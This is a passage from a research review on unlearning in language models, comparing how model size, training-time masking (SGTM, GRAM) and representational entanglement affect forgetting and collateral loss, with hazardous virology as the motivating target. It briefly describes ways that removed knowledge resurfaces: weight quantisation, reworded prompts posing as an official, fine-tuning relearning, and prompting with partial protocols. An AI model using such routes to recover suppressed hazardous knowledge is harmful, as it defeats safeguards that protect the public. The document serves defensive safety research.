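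Other tests suggest that much does remain. A statistical comparison easily distinguished the unlearned Llama-2 model from one never trained on the fictional authors, whichever unlearning method was used. In a separate experiment, Di Gennaro and colleagues removed the text of Harry Potter books from a 7-billion-parameter model and then rounded its weights to 4 bits, a common way to save memory. After SimNPO, rounding raised the score for repeating passages word for word from 0 to 71 out of 100. After MASC, the score stayed below 1. SimNPO, one of the two methods in the size comparison, can therefore leave text in the weights that ordinary tests don't detect. Di Gennaro and colleagues did not repeat this check at different model sizes.

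*Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* found the opposite, that larger models are harder to make forget, and it also used Qwen2.5 models. But its targets were real people, who appeared throughout the models' pretraining data. Fictional authors that a model learned a few hours earlier may be easier to unlearn, so a result about them could understate how hard it is to make large models forget virology.

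### Invented biographies in small models

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, had more control over their models' knowledge because they trained the models from scratch. They trained four models with the GPT-2 architecture, at 20, 50, 124 and 210 million parameters, on the same data, so the amount of training text did not grow with model size. However, even the largest model is tiny by current standards, and all its knowledge comes from the experiment's data.

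The data described 10,000 invented people. Each had a six-sentence biography that gave their birthday, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and employer's city. Each also had six questions, such as which company the person worked for. The training data included everyone's biography, but questions and answers for only half of the people. The models still learned to answer questions about the other half with around 80% accuracy, so they could use facts from the biographies in a different form.

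Krishnan and colleagues then made the models unlearn one attribute, such as the employer, for one group of people. They trained only on questions and answers, not on the biographies. Their main method combined gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make the correct answer less likely, with ordinary training on questions about the people to be remembered. They then tested each fact by asking the question, and by giving the model the start of a biography to see whether it completed the sentence with the right employer.

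In the 20-million-parameter model, accuracy on the targeted questions fell below 20%. Accuracy on questions about uninvolved people also dropped by about 25%, while completion of those people's biographies dropped by only 10%, so unlearning had damaged the model's ability to answer questions more than its knowledge of the facts.

For the targeted people, the gap between scores on the two tests widened as the models grew. Larger models stopped answering the questions but still completed the biographies correctly. SimNPO produced the same pattern. Krishnan and colleagues express these scores relative to each model's own starting level, so a higher starting score cannot explain the difference.

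### More precise removal, or less removal

The larger models' unlearning could be seen as more precise. The training was meant to stop the models answering certain questions, and the larger ones changed that behaviour while keeping more of their other behaviour intact. This fits the idea that a larger model has enough capacity to keep different behaviours separate. A small model may use much the same parameters to answer a question about an employer and to complete a sentence about one, so damage to the first ability would spread to the second.

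Krishnan and colleagues interpret it instead as evidence that information is harder to remove from larger models. The biography contains the fact that the model was supposed to lose. A model that doesn't answer when asked where someone worked, but completes "She worked at" with the right company, still contains that fact. In an extreme case, they trained the models to reply "I don't know" to the targeted questions, and biography completion never fell below 98%, which few people would call precise removal.

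Both readings can be true, since unlearning may change a larger model more narrowly and therefore remove less. For weapons knowledge, the second reading is what matters. A user who gets no answer to a question about a pathogen could instead paste in the first half of a protocol, and a large model could complete it even if it failed every WMDP question.

There is also a duller explanation. Krishnan and colleagues tuned the method separately and settled on different values for the smaller and larger models:

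| Setting | 20M and 50M | 124M and 210M |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0002 | 0.00008 |
| Weight on the data to be kept | 20 | 25 |

The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 2.5 times lower for the two larger models, and the weight on retention was a quarter higher. All four models trained for the same 20 passes. Gentler training would leave more of the biographies intact at any size. The fair comparisons are therefore between the models with matching settings, those with 20 and 50 million parameters and those with 124 and 210 million, but Krishnan and colleagues do not discuss these pairs separately. They also draw no conclusion about whether the larger models lost less knowledge of other people, which would be the collateral loss here.

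They mainly studied how a fact's frequency in the training data affects unlearning. Some of the biographies appeared ten times as often as others in training, and these were harder to unlearn at every model size. The same was true of real facts in OLMo-7B, a model whose training data are public. After similar losses of utility, it had forgotten the capitals of rarely mentioned countries much more thoroughly than those of often mentioned ones. If this carries over to biology, elementary virology might survive unlearning better than specialist protocols because more texts contain it. The effect would also complicate comparisons between released models, because most facts appear more often in larger training sets.

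In the OLMo experiments, the model got considerably worse at answering general questions in its own words, but its scores on shortened versions of MMLU and HellaSwag, another multiple-choice test, did not fall. Choosing among four given answers is easier than producing one, so studies that rely on MMLU may miss some of the loss of general knowledge, at any model size.

### Senators and Harry Potter

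In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2026, revised from a 2025 preprint), Shah, Hu and Le worked with larger models and real knowledge. They removed facts about US senators from 2000 to 2010 and, in separate runs, facts about Harry Potter. Only two of their four models, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, belong to the same family and generation.

They compared two methods. WHP, which other researchers devised to make a model forget the Harry Potter books, trains the model to continue texts about the target with generic wording. GA+KL combines gradient ascent on the target with a penalty on changes to other predictions. In the 13-billion-parameter model, WHP lowered accuracy on questions about senators only from 55.5% to 50.6%, averaged over several phrasings of each question. GA+KL lowered it to 29.4%.

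The results for senators in all four models were:

| Model | General ability kept | Drop in recall with WHP | Drop in recall with GA+KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 93.2% | 30 points | 34 points |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 94.0% | 29 points | 36 points |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 95.3% | 8 points | 32 points |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 95.2% | 5 points | 27 points |

General ability is a model's score on a general benchmark as a percentage of its score before unlearning, so it does correct for the starting level. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 kept about one percentage point more than the 7-billion one, but it also forgot less about senators, and with WHP it forgot hardly anything. Shah and colleagues give one general-ability figure per model rather than one for each method, so we can't compare either method's forgetting with the loss of general ability it caused.

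Size does not obviously explain the rest of the table either. WHP removed only slightly more of the target knowledge from LLaMA-3.1-8B than from the 13-billion-parameter model, and the two kept the same amount of general ability. The choice of target matters too. When Shah and colleagues removed Harry Potter with GA+KL, recall dropped slightly more in the larger LLaMA-2, by 41 points in the 13-billion-parameter model and 37 in the 7-billion one.

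They also tried to recover the facts by rewording the questions, for example by claiming to be an official who needed confirmation. After WHP, this raised the 13-billion-parameter model's recall of senators from 30.3% to 48.7%, but the 7-billion-parameter model's only from 6.0% to 8.3%. For Harry Potter, rewording lowered the larger model's recall from 23.7% to 18.3%. A larger model can evidently have more left to recover, though not for every target.

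Within a single model, which facts survived depended on the unlearning method. Shah and colleagues scored each question by how closely the people and things it names are connected in the source texts. Before unlearning, models were better at recalling well-connected facts. WHP weakened this pattern, and GA+KL reversed it, making well-connected facts the least likely to survive. If gradient ascent does the most harm where connections are densest, benign virology would be at high risk, since it is closely connected to the hazardous knowledge being targeted. Shah and colleagues did not test this, because they scored only questions about the facts they wanted to remove.

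### Models that also read images

*Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* compares the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5. Both models first learned personal details of 20 fictitious people, such as their jobs and medical conditions, from pictures and questions. After this training, the smaller model got 91.5% of the details correct and the larger got 96.4%. Both then unlearned a fifth of the material, using the same settings.

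The table shows the loss on MMBench, a test of general ability with images, and the share of details the models still got right when a question named the person. In this experiment, DPO trains a model to refuse rather than give the true answer. Each cell lists the figure for the 7-billion-parameter model first, then the figure for the 13-billion-parameter model.

| Method | MMBench points lost | Details left about people to forget | Details kept about other people |
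|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.7 / 0.3 | 27% / 40% | 57% / 68% |
| Gradient Difference | 0.6 / 0.6 | 29% / 41% | 75% / 78% |
| KL minimisation | 1.1 / 0.4 | 27% / 40% | 57% / 68% |
| DPO | 1.7 / 0.7 | 42% / 45% | 71% / 65% |
| NPO | 2.6 / 0.3 | 22% / 36% | 50% / 63% |

The larger model lost less general ability with four of the five methods, and the paper concludes that larger models have a more resilient internal representation. But with most methods the larger model also forgot much less, so it may have lost less general ability because unlearning had changed it less.

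DPO comes closest to making the two models forget equally, leaving 42% and 45% of the details. With DPO, the larger model still lost less than half as many points on MMBench, but it kept fewer details about the other fictitious people (65% against 71%), despite having known more to begin with. For hazardous biology, the equivalent would be a larger model that loses less on MMLU overall but more on virology. One method and one pair of models are not enough to establish that this happens. The two models also forgot less equally on questions that refer to a person only by the picture, where DPO left 41% of the details in the smaller model and 54% in the larger.

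Method mattered at least as much as model size. The 7-billion-parameter model with Gradient Difference forgot more than the 13-billion-parameter model with NPO, and it also retained more information about other people.

*What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* tested the same two LLaVA models with other data, and the results were similar to those for the invented biographies. With one method, both models scored 42.4% on the people to be forgotten, but two other measures of leftover information were higher in the larger model, at 21.8% against 11.8% and 31.1% against 13.3%.

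### The size comparisons side by side

| Study | Sizes | Target | Benign measure | Direction of the size effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Di Gennaro and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 7B | Fictional authors | TOFU utility, as an absolute score | Higher utility in larger models, from unknown starting levels; similar forgetting |
| *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* | Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 3B | Well-known people | General benchmarks | No change in utility; larger models forget less |
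| Krishnan and colleagues | GPT-2, 20M to 210M | One attribute of invented people | Questions and biographies about other people | No conclusion on benign loss; larger models keep more of the target in biographies |
| Shah and colleagues | LLaMA-2, 7B and 13B | Senators; Harry Potter | General benchmark, relative to the original model | About one point less lost at 13B; less forgetting of senators |
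| *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* | LLaVA-1.5, 7B and 13B | Fictitious people | MMBench; details about other people | Mostly less lost at 13B, with less forgetting |
| *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* | LLaVA-1.5, 7B and 13B; Qwen3-VL, 4B and 8B | Individual people | Questions about other people | No consistent direction |

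## Training a model so that biology can be cut out

Removing knowledge of a field from a finished model is difficult partly because nobody chose where in the parameters that knowledge would be stored. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) choose the location before training. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), reserves a small part of the model for one field, steers what the model learns about that field into that part, and deletes the part after training.

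Shilov and colleagues used SGTM to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters that they trained on Wikipedia. The model lost little general knowledge, but it lost much more of its knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment. In a separate experiment on models with 8 to 64 million parameters, larger models stored less of the target knowledge outside the part reserved for it. This result concerns how completely the target knowledge can be removed, and they did not report how much benign knowledge was lost at each size.

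### Three routes through training

SGTM reserves something in every layer. In the Wikipedia model it was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 units in the MLP, which together make up about 2% of the parameters in the layers. Training then treats three kinds of text differently:

| Text | When the model predicts | When the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled biology | The whole model takes part | Only the reserved parameters change |
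| A sample of benign text | The reserved parameters are zero | Only the other parameters change |
| Everything else | The whole model takes part | All parameters change |

Out of every 1,000 tokens of Wikipedia, about 37 were labelled biology, 96 belonged to the benign sample and 867 trained everything.

For labelled biology, the training program computes gradients for all parameters, then sets the gradients outside the reserved part to zero before updating the model. The reserved parameters can still use the knowledge of English stored in the rest of the model, because the whole model makes the prediction. Training on the benign sample teaches the rest of the model to work without the reserved part. Otherwise it might depend on parameters that will later be removed.

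The remaining text represents what a classifier can't sort with confidence, and some of it will contain biology. SGTM relies on an effect called absorption to keep that biology from spreading through the model. Once the reserved part has learned from labelled biology, it also responds to biology in unlabelled text and reduces the model's errors there, which leaves the other parameters less to learn.

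Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with part of the model reserved for Spanish. Even with masking switched off, Spanish text produced much larger gradients in the reserved part than English text did. In the rest of the model, both languages produced gradients of similar size, so the evidence for absorption is clearer in the reserved part than outside it.

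### Gradient routing, the earlier version

The idea comes from *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), which controlled which data could train which region of a network. That method blocks gradients at chosen activations, whereas SGTM blocks them at chosen parameters. Blocking at an activation also stops the learning signal from reaching earlier layers, and it still lets target text update some parameters outside the reserved region. When Shilov and colleagues tried the older method on Wikipedia, the model's final losses were about the same as those a model trained on filtered text had reached after only 20% of its training.

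Cloud and colleagues had already applied gradient routing to virology, in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They labeled individual tokens rather than whole documents. They chose 20 tokens, including "virus", "influenza" and "DNA", and routed the learning from those tokens to 80 MLP units in each of the first eight layers.

Deleting these units raised loss more on general text than on the target. Loss rose by 1.94 on educational web pages and by 1.69 on papers from WMDP's biology forget set. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on general text for 32 steps to repair it, and on two papers from the forget set to try to restore its knowledge of virology. After that, loss was 0.18 above its original level on the biology papers and 0.03 above it on general text.

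The lasting effect was therefore selective, though much smaller than the initial one. It remained when Cloud and colleagues excluded the 20 routed tokens from the calculation, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words. But the 20 tokens include "cell" and "vaccine", which school textbooks use, and the web pages are too broad a test to show whether the model kept its knowledge of school biology.

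### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

For the larger SGTM experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They labeled each article with the topic that Wikipedia's own classifier scored highest. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. They tested the finished model on unseen articles in three groups: biology, adjacent topics (medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment) and general topics (culture, geography, and history and society).

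They compared it with an ordinary model trained on everything and with models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed the biology articles, and the strict filter also removed the adjacent ones. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the models with filtered data trained on more of the remaining text.

The weakly filtered model was trained without the biology articles, so it can serve as the retrained baseline that most unlearning studies lack. It shows roughly how much adjacent knowledge a model loses from that omission alone. The baseline is imperfect because articles under other headings also contain biology.

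Raw losses are hard to interpret, since going from 3 to 2 takes far more training than going from 10 to 9. Shilov and colleagues therefore converted them into computing power. They trained ordinary models with 34, 64, 125 and 254 million parameters and fitted a curve for each group of topics:

loss = α × C^(−β)

C is the computing power used in training, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. From this curve they could read off how much computing an ordinary model would need to reach a given loss:

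compute penalty = 1 − (computing needed for this loss) / (computing actually used by the ordinary model)

A penalty of 38% means that the model predicts a topic as well as an ordinary model trained with 62% as much compute, not that it has lost 38% of its knowledge. If β were 0.1, a loss only 5% above the ordinary model's would give a penalty of 39%.

| Test articles | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
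|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Adjacent topics | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General topics | 5% or 6% | −10% | −15% |

Shilov and colleagues give the general penalty as 5% in two places and 6% in two others. Both figures refer to the same chart, so the difference is unimportant and probably comes from rounding or an earlier draft. They attribute the penalty to the gradient masking, but much of it may arise because the labelled biology text, which makes up 3.7% of the training data, does not train the parameters that remain after the biology is cut out.

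The filtered models have negative penalties because training that would have gone to biology went to other topics instead. SGTM's penalty looks somewhat larger when compared with theirs. On general topics, SGTM matched an ordinary model trained with about 95% as much compute, while the weakly filtered model matched one trained with 110%, so SGTM's figure is about 14% lower.

SGTM's penalty was larger in adjacent topics, at 38%, compared with 7% for the weak filter. Some of the extra loss may be unavoidable. An article on an infectious disease contains a lot of biology even if the classifier labels it as medicine, and a model with less knowledge of biology should predict it less well. Shilov and colleagues expect that a perfect filter, which would remove the biology in such articles too, would also do more damage than the weak one.

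Absorption could explain part of the rest. If the reserved part responds to biology in unlabelled text, it may also respond to similar medical text and learn medicine that is lost when that part is removed. Nine tenths of the medical articles could have trained the reserved part in this way. Shilov and colleagues didn't test this explanation. If it is right, absorption helps SGTM remove biology thoroughly but also makes it remove some knowledge of closely related subjects.

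They argue that SGTM nevertheless offers the better trade-off. At each stage of training, they plotted a model's loss on biology against its loss on benign topics. When two models had the same benign loss, the SGTM model had the higher biology loss, whether the benign topics were general or adjacent to biology. Most unlearning studies lack a matched comparison like this, although this one matches models on benign loss and compares their forgetting, rather than the reverse. A developer who wants the best medical knowledge from a fixed training budget, and can tolerate the model knowing a little more biology, would still choose the weak filter.

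Shilov and colleagues repeated the experiment with military topics as the target and history, biography and transport as the adjacent topics, and found the same pattern. None of these results can be compared with the virology scores from RMU, because the models were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP and the researchers measured only how well they predicted text. They also note that biology's share of Wikipedia is probably larger than the share of hazardous text in real training data.

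### Removal that fine-tuning does not quickly undo

SGTM does appear to remove knowledge and not just suppress it. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the ordinary model:

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied to the finished ordinary model | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
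| SGTM | 92 million |

A model that is worse at everything might also relearn biology more slowly. To check this, the researchers repeated the attack on filtered models from earlier in training, which were as bad at general topics as the SGTM model. In this comparison, the SGTM model took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model. The SGTM model's biology loss fell faster at first, so some of the knowledge may have been easy to restore, but most of it was not.

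In the same runs, strict separation weakened the SGTM model's knowledge of biology even before the reserved part was deleted. Its compute penalty on biology was already 85%, because so few of its parameters had been trained on biology articles. That version would be a poor expert model for a company to offer vetted virologists.

A looser variant reserved 256 MLP units per layer and let biology text train the word embeddings and the output weights of each MLP too. Its penalty on biology was 30% before deletion and 88% after. Before deletion it was also close to the ordinary model elsewhere, with a 3% penalty on adjacent topics and a 1% gain on general ones. More sharing made a better expert model but left more biology behind. (*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* later used SGTM to vary the amount of sharing deliberately.)

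### Leakage in models with 8 to 64 million parameters

Shilov and colleagues studied the effect of size in the simpler setting of children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the target. They left some of the Spanish unlabelled, so that it could train the whole model, and measured how much of it the model still knew after deletion. They call this leakage:

leakage = E / U

U is the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens in the training text. E is the number of Spanish tokens that would give an ordinary model the same loss on Spanish. To estimate E, the researchers trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, then interpolated between the results.

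In one run with the 64-million-parameter model, 20% of the Spanish was unlabelled, or 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 Spanish tokens:

leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.0067

So the surviving parameters learned as much from about 150 unlabelled tokens as they would from one token in ordinary training. A filter that missed the same text would have a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model would learn from all of it.

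Shilov and colleagues tried four model sizes (8, 18, 34 and 64 million parameters), and larger models leaked less at every share of unlabelled Spanish. In the largest model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. They take this as a sign that SGTM will become more effective in larger models.

Leakage measures how much target knowledge remains, not collateral loss. Its formula doesn't include performance on English, so a larger model could leak less Spanish and lose either more English or less. General damage to a model's abilities could even lower its leakage, since anything that makes it worse at predicting Spanish reduces E.

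Shilov and colleagues do not report the loss on English for each of the four sizes. Their Wikipedia runs at several sizes can't be used instead, because those were ordinary models trained only to fit the curves for the compute penalty. At 64 million parameters, with 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model ended up about as good at English as a model trained on filtered text was 80% of the way through its training. This result and the 5% or 6% penalty at 254 million parameters don't show that the penalty falls with size, because the text, the target and the reference model all differ.

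The target also makes separation easier than it would be for weapons knowledge. Spanish and English stories use largely different words, so almost any token identifies the language, whereas advanced and introductory virology share much of their vocabulary.

The share of the network that was reserved also changed with model size. Shilov and colleagues kept the reserved part at one attention head and 64 MLP units per layer, which was one in eight of the MLP units in the smallest model but one in 32 in the largest. The larger models leaked less even though a smaller share of their units was available to hold Spanish, which makes the leakage result somewhat more impressive. But any measurement of English would have been biased in the larger models' favour, because deletion removed a smaller share of the network.

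The larger models also trained for longer. The largest took about eight times as many steps as the smallest, so it had far more labelled Spanish text from which to learn what belonged in the reserved part.

After deletion, a model may give Spanish words unreasonably low probabilities, so its loss overstates how much knowledge was removed. In their other experiments, Shilov and colleagues corrected for this by adjusting the model's overall tendency to produce each word. They left the correction out of the leakage measurements to keep the comparison across sizes simple. If deletion lowers these probabilities more in larger models, that could account for some of the trend.

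### Removable modules in models with up to 5 billion parameters

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* applies the approach to much larger models. Its method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small module to every MLP for each sensitive field. The researchers chose virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Text from a field always trains that field's module, but trains the rest of the model only some of the time. Deleting the module after training removes most of what the model learned about the field.

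At all seven model sizes, each module was about a tenth the size of the MLP it was attached to, so its share did not shrink as it did in the leakage experiment. The four fields together always had 1% as much text as the general material.

The researchers measured performance with a compute ratio, which is the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. A ratio of 1 means the model matches the fully trained ordinary model, and 0.6 means it matches the ordinary model 60% of the way through training. To compare model sizes, they kept the virology module and removed the other three.

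Performance on general text was slightly below the ordinary model's, by roughly the same amount at every size, while performance on the removed fields fell further behind as the models grew. This is consistent with removal becoming more targeted in larger models.

But models trained on filtered text showed the same trend, even though they had never read the removed text and so had nothing to separate. (Other researchers have filtered medical text at sizes from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.) The GRAM researchers suggest that the trend has more to do with what the ordinary model learns at each size. A small model's progress in nuclear physics is mostly progress in English, which it can learn from any text. A large model also learns a good deal of physics from the physics papers, so it loses more without them.

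The summary of *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* on Anthropic's alignment blog adds that the larger models still performed better in the removed fields in absolute terms, and absolute performance is what matters for misuse.

The benign measure is also too broad to show whether adjacent knowledge survives. About 83% of the training text was educational web pages and 15% was ordinary code, so the general score, like an MMLU average, can hide losses in a narrow area. The models kept virology, which is far from cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. The researchers did not run a fairer test, which would be to remove the virology module and measure introductory biology at every model size. They acknowledge that no method may be able to separate a harmful ability cleanly from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

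The results for the largest models also have problems. The researchers trained only one model of each kind at 2 and 5 billion parameters. At 5 billion, they also changed how they combined gradients from different batches. The virology score at that size was higher than the trend at smaller sizes would suggest, and they attribute this to the change in method, not to size.

Larger models were also harder to retrain on the removed fields, but the test was weaker for them. The attacker always had about half a million tokens per field, which was a smaller fraction of the ordinary model's training data at larger sizes. At 800 million parameters, GRAM resisted this fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, while the fine-tuning mostly reversed an unlearning method applied after training.

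GRAM's advantage over filtering appears when labels are missing. In a test on a model with 400 million parameters, the researchers hid half of the labels. The compute ratio for the removed fields was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering, because filtering left the unlabelled text in the training data. GRAM's ratio for general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99. They tested only one size, so the test does not show whether absorption becomes stronger in larger models, as the leakage results suggest it does.

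Like filtering, SGTM and GRAM have to be in place when training begins. The GRAM researchers don't yet know whether the separation lasts through the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Anthropic, the AI company that collaborated on GRAM, says it has not used the method in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

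## An experiment on shared representations and collateral loss

Larger models might lose less benign knowledge if they store different fields more separately and if separate storage reduces collateral loss. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt tested the second condition in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (September 2026). They trained six models of 254 million parameters on the same Wikipedia text, but varied how much structure biology shared with other subjects inside the model, which they call entanglement.

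When the models forgot the same amount of biology, the least entangled ones lost about four times less benign performance with two of the three unlearning methods. This is good evidence that something about separate storage makes removal more targeted. But all six models are the same size, so the experiment can't show whether larger models are less entangled. Studies that measure separation at several sizes have mixed results, and none compares hazardous biology with benign biology.

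### Six models trained on the same text

Wybitul and colleagues used SGTM to vary entanglement. SGTM confines what a model learns from biology text to a small, reserved part of the model. Unlike Shilov and colleagues, who deleted that part after training, they kept it because they wanted only the separation that the masking produces.

The six models differ in when the masking began. One model trained normally throughout, and the others used masking for the last 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of their training steps. Wybitul and colleagues put the masked steps at the end because even a few scattered through training would have separated biology considerably. Once the reserved part responds to biology, it also absorbs biology during ordinary steps.

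The forget set is biology, the adjacent topics are again medicine, chemistry and the environment, and all other topics count as benign. The unlearning methods use biology and benign articles for training but never adjacent ones, so nothing in training directly protects adjacent knowledge.

Earlier studies had kept the model fixed and changed the data or the unlearning method. In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) removed sets of 3,000 images from image classifiers. The sets differed in how much their activations in the classifier overlapped with those of the remaining images, and every method tested did worse on sets with more overlap. Methods that retrain the classifier to give the forgotten images false labels did worst. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a false label on one image spreads to similar images that the classifier should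 keep. But each set contained different images, and some sets may have been harder to forget for other reasons. Training six models on the same text avoids this problem.

### How to measure entanglement

To compare two groups of articles, Wybitul and colleagues ran passages from both through a model. They averaged the final-layer activations over each passage to get one point in a 1,024-dimensional space, then scaled every point to the same distance from the origin. Entanglement is the degree to which the two groups of points overlap.

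Their main measure is the variance entanglement score, which comes from Zhao and colleagues:

score = (spread of cloud A + spread of cloud B) / separation of the clouds

The spread of a cloud is the average squared distance of its points from their own centre. The separation is the average squared distance of the two clouds' centres from the centre of all the points. A higher score means more entanglement.

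Suppose there were only one dimension, with two benign passages at 1 and 3 and two biology passages at 5 and 7. Each pair has a spread of 1. Their centres, 2 and 6, are both 2 away from the overall centre of 4, so the separation is (2² + 2²) / 2 = 4 and the score is (1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5. If the biology passages moved to 3 and 5, the separation would fall to 1 and the score would rise to 2.

The other two measures are the maximum mean discrepancy and the sliced 2-Wasserstein distance. The maximum mean discrepancy compares how similar points are within each cloud with how similar they are between the clouds. The sliced 2-Wasserstein distance is roughly how far the points of one cloud would have to move to form the other, averaged over many random directions.

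Biology became more separate from benign text on all three measures as the share of masked training grew. Most of the change came between 40% and 60%, so the six models are closer to two groups of three than to an even series. Biology also separated from the adjacent topics, about two thirds as much as from benign text. Benign and adjacent articles separated from each other too, though three to four times less. Wybitul and colleagues think this happened because adjacent articles contain unlabelled biology, some of which the reserved part absorbed.

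These measures describe only the last layer, where activations largely reflect which word comes next. RMU works at layer 7 of 16, and the clouds may overlap more or less there. Shah and colleagues use "entanglement" differently, to mean how densely a single fact connects to others. A simple statistical model based on that property could predict fairly well, before any unlearning, whether a language model would still answer correctly afterward.

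### Benign loss at the same degree of forgetting

Wybitul and colleagues applied three unlearning methods to each model:

- Weighted gradient ascent makes biology text less likely, concentrating on the words the model predicts most confidently, while continuing ordinary training on benign text.
- Weight divergence regularisation trains on benign text alone while pushing the parameters away from their original values, so that the model forgets whatever this training does not maintain.
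- RMU scrambles activations on biology text, with the benign articles as its retain set.

They ran each method with four to six settings and repeated every run with five random seeds. They stopped each run once the model's biology loss was slightly higher than that of a model trained without biology articles, because any further increase would reflect general damage. For each model and method, they plotted the rise in benign loss against the rise in biology loss.

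This let Wybitul and colleagues compare the models at the same level of forgetting, where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. After that rise, the probability the model gives the correct next token is typically a third lower than before (e^−0.4 ≈ 0.67). The table shows how many times larger the ordinary model's losses were than those of the most disentangled models, which were trained with masking in at least 60% of steps.

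| Method | Loss on benign text | Loss on adjacent topics |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times | About 4 times |
| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times, with overlapping error bars | Same order, with overlapping error bars |
| RMU | About 4 times | No clear order |

Weighted gradient ascent gave the most convincing result. The ordinary model lost the most benign performance at every degree of forgetting, and the six models split into the same two groups as on the entanglement measures. The benign loss therefore seems to follow the measured separation, not just the number of masked steps.

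The evidence from weight divergence regularisation is weaker because the differences are small compared with the variation between seeds. However, on adjacent topics the averages for all six models were in the expected order. If the models did not differ, there would be a 1 in 720 chance of getting that order.

There were two exceptions with RMU. The model with masking in 20% of its steps did about as well as the disentangled group, although its measured entanglement was close to the ordinary model's. On adjacent topics, the curves for the six models largely overlapped. Wybitul and colleagues conclude that the losses on these topics were too small to rank the models, not that entanglement has no effect.

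RMU's losses were small throughout. On benign text, they were about a hundredth of those from weight divergence regularisation. If that method raised benign loss by 0.1, RMU would raise it by about 0.001, and a fourfold reduction in that increase would make little practical difference. The collapse in virology that Li and colleagues found with RMU would not show up in this experiment, because Wybitul and colleagues tried to remove all of biology, including introductory virology.

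### What else the masking changed

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement in isolation. They changed the training procedure, which may also have altered other properties of the models.

One likely candidate is location. SGTM concentrates biology knowledge in a small part of the model, which might make it easier to remove whether or not the two sets of activations overlap. The unlearning methods weren't given the location of the reserved part, but their updates could still have affected it most. Location and entanglement probably changed together, so the jump between 40 and 60% could come from either or both.

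The models may also have known different amounts of biology before the deletion. Shilov and colleagues found that masking throughout training weakened a model's knowledge of biology before they deleted anything. Wybitul and colleagues used the same reserved part, so their most heavily masked model probably knew less biology than the ordinary one. They measured each model's losses from its own starting point, but weakly learned knowledge may be easier to remove. Krishnan and colleagues found something similar with facts that were rare in the training data.

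They also trained only one model at each level of masking. The five seeds show how much unlearning varies, but not how much two models trained with the same masking would differ. Chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain the clear split under weighted gradient ascent, but they could easily explain one out-of-place model under RMU.

### Some overlap comes from the subjects themselves

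A larger model could benefit in the same way only if its representations were less entangled. There may be a limit to how far they can be separated, because part of the overlap between two subjects is in the texts rather than in the model.

*PreUnlearn* tested how well the texts alone predict collateral loss. Its researchers used three methods to unlearn 100 small sets of Wikipedia passages, covering ten topics, from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On average, damage was greatest on the targeted passages, smaller on other passages about the same topic and smallest on other topics. With gradient ascent on the Llama model, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose 5.2-fold on the targeted passages, 3.8-fold on other passages about the same topic and 2.4-fold on other topics.

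They express this as damage per unit of forgetting:

ratio = log(rise in perplexity on benign text) / log(rise in perplexity on the forget set)

A ratio of 0 means perfectly selective unlearning, and 1 means equal damage to both. The averages above give about 0.81 for the same topic and 0.54 for other topics. These ratios are high partly because gradient ascent does nothing to protect benign text.

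The researchers then tried to predict the ratio before any unlearning. For the Llama model and gradient ascent, their best predictors accounted for 71 to 82% of the ratio's variation on topics not used to build them. Comparisons between the two texts, such as their distance in meaning and overlap in vocabulary, were the most useful for prediction. A larger model might distinguish similar texts better, but the vocabulary that an introductory virology chapter shares with a hazardous protocol doesn't depend on model size. The two models in this experiment have 7 and 8 billion parameters, so the results can't show whether size lowers the ratio.

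### Separation in models of different size

Nobody appears to have calculated the variance entanglement score for biology and other text across several sizes of one model family. The closest measurements are of whether different kinds of text or task depend on different neurons, the individual units in a model's MLPs.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, are the only ones to include biomedicine. They measured how strongly each neuron responds to questions in four areas: biomedicine, quantitative subjects, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. They tested Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion parameters), Llama-3.2 (3 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). If a neuron responded equally to all four areas, each would account for 25% of its activity. Of 939,008 neurons in the three models, none had more than 60% of its activity in any one area, and 99% had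 no more than 39%.

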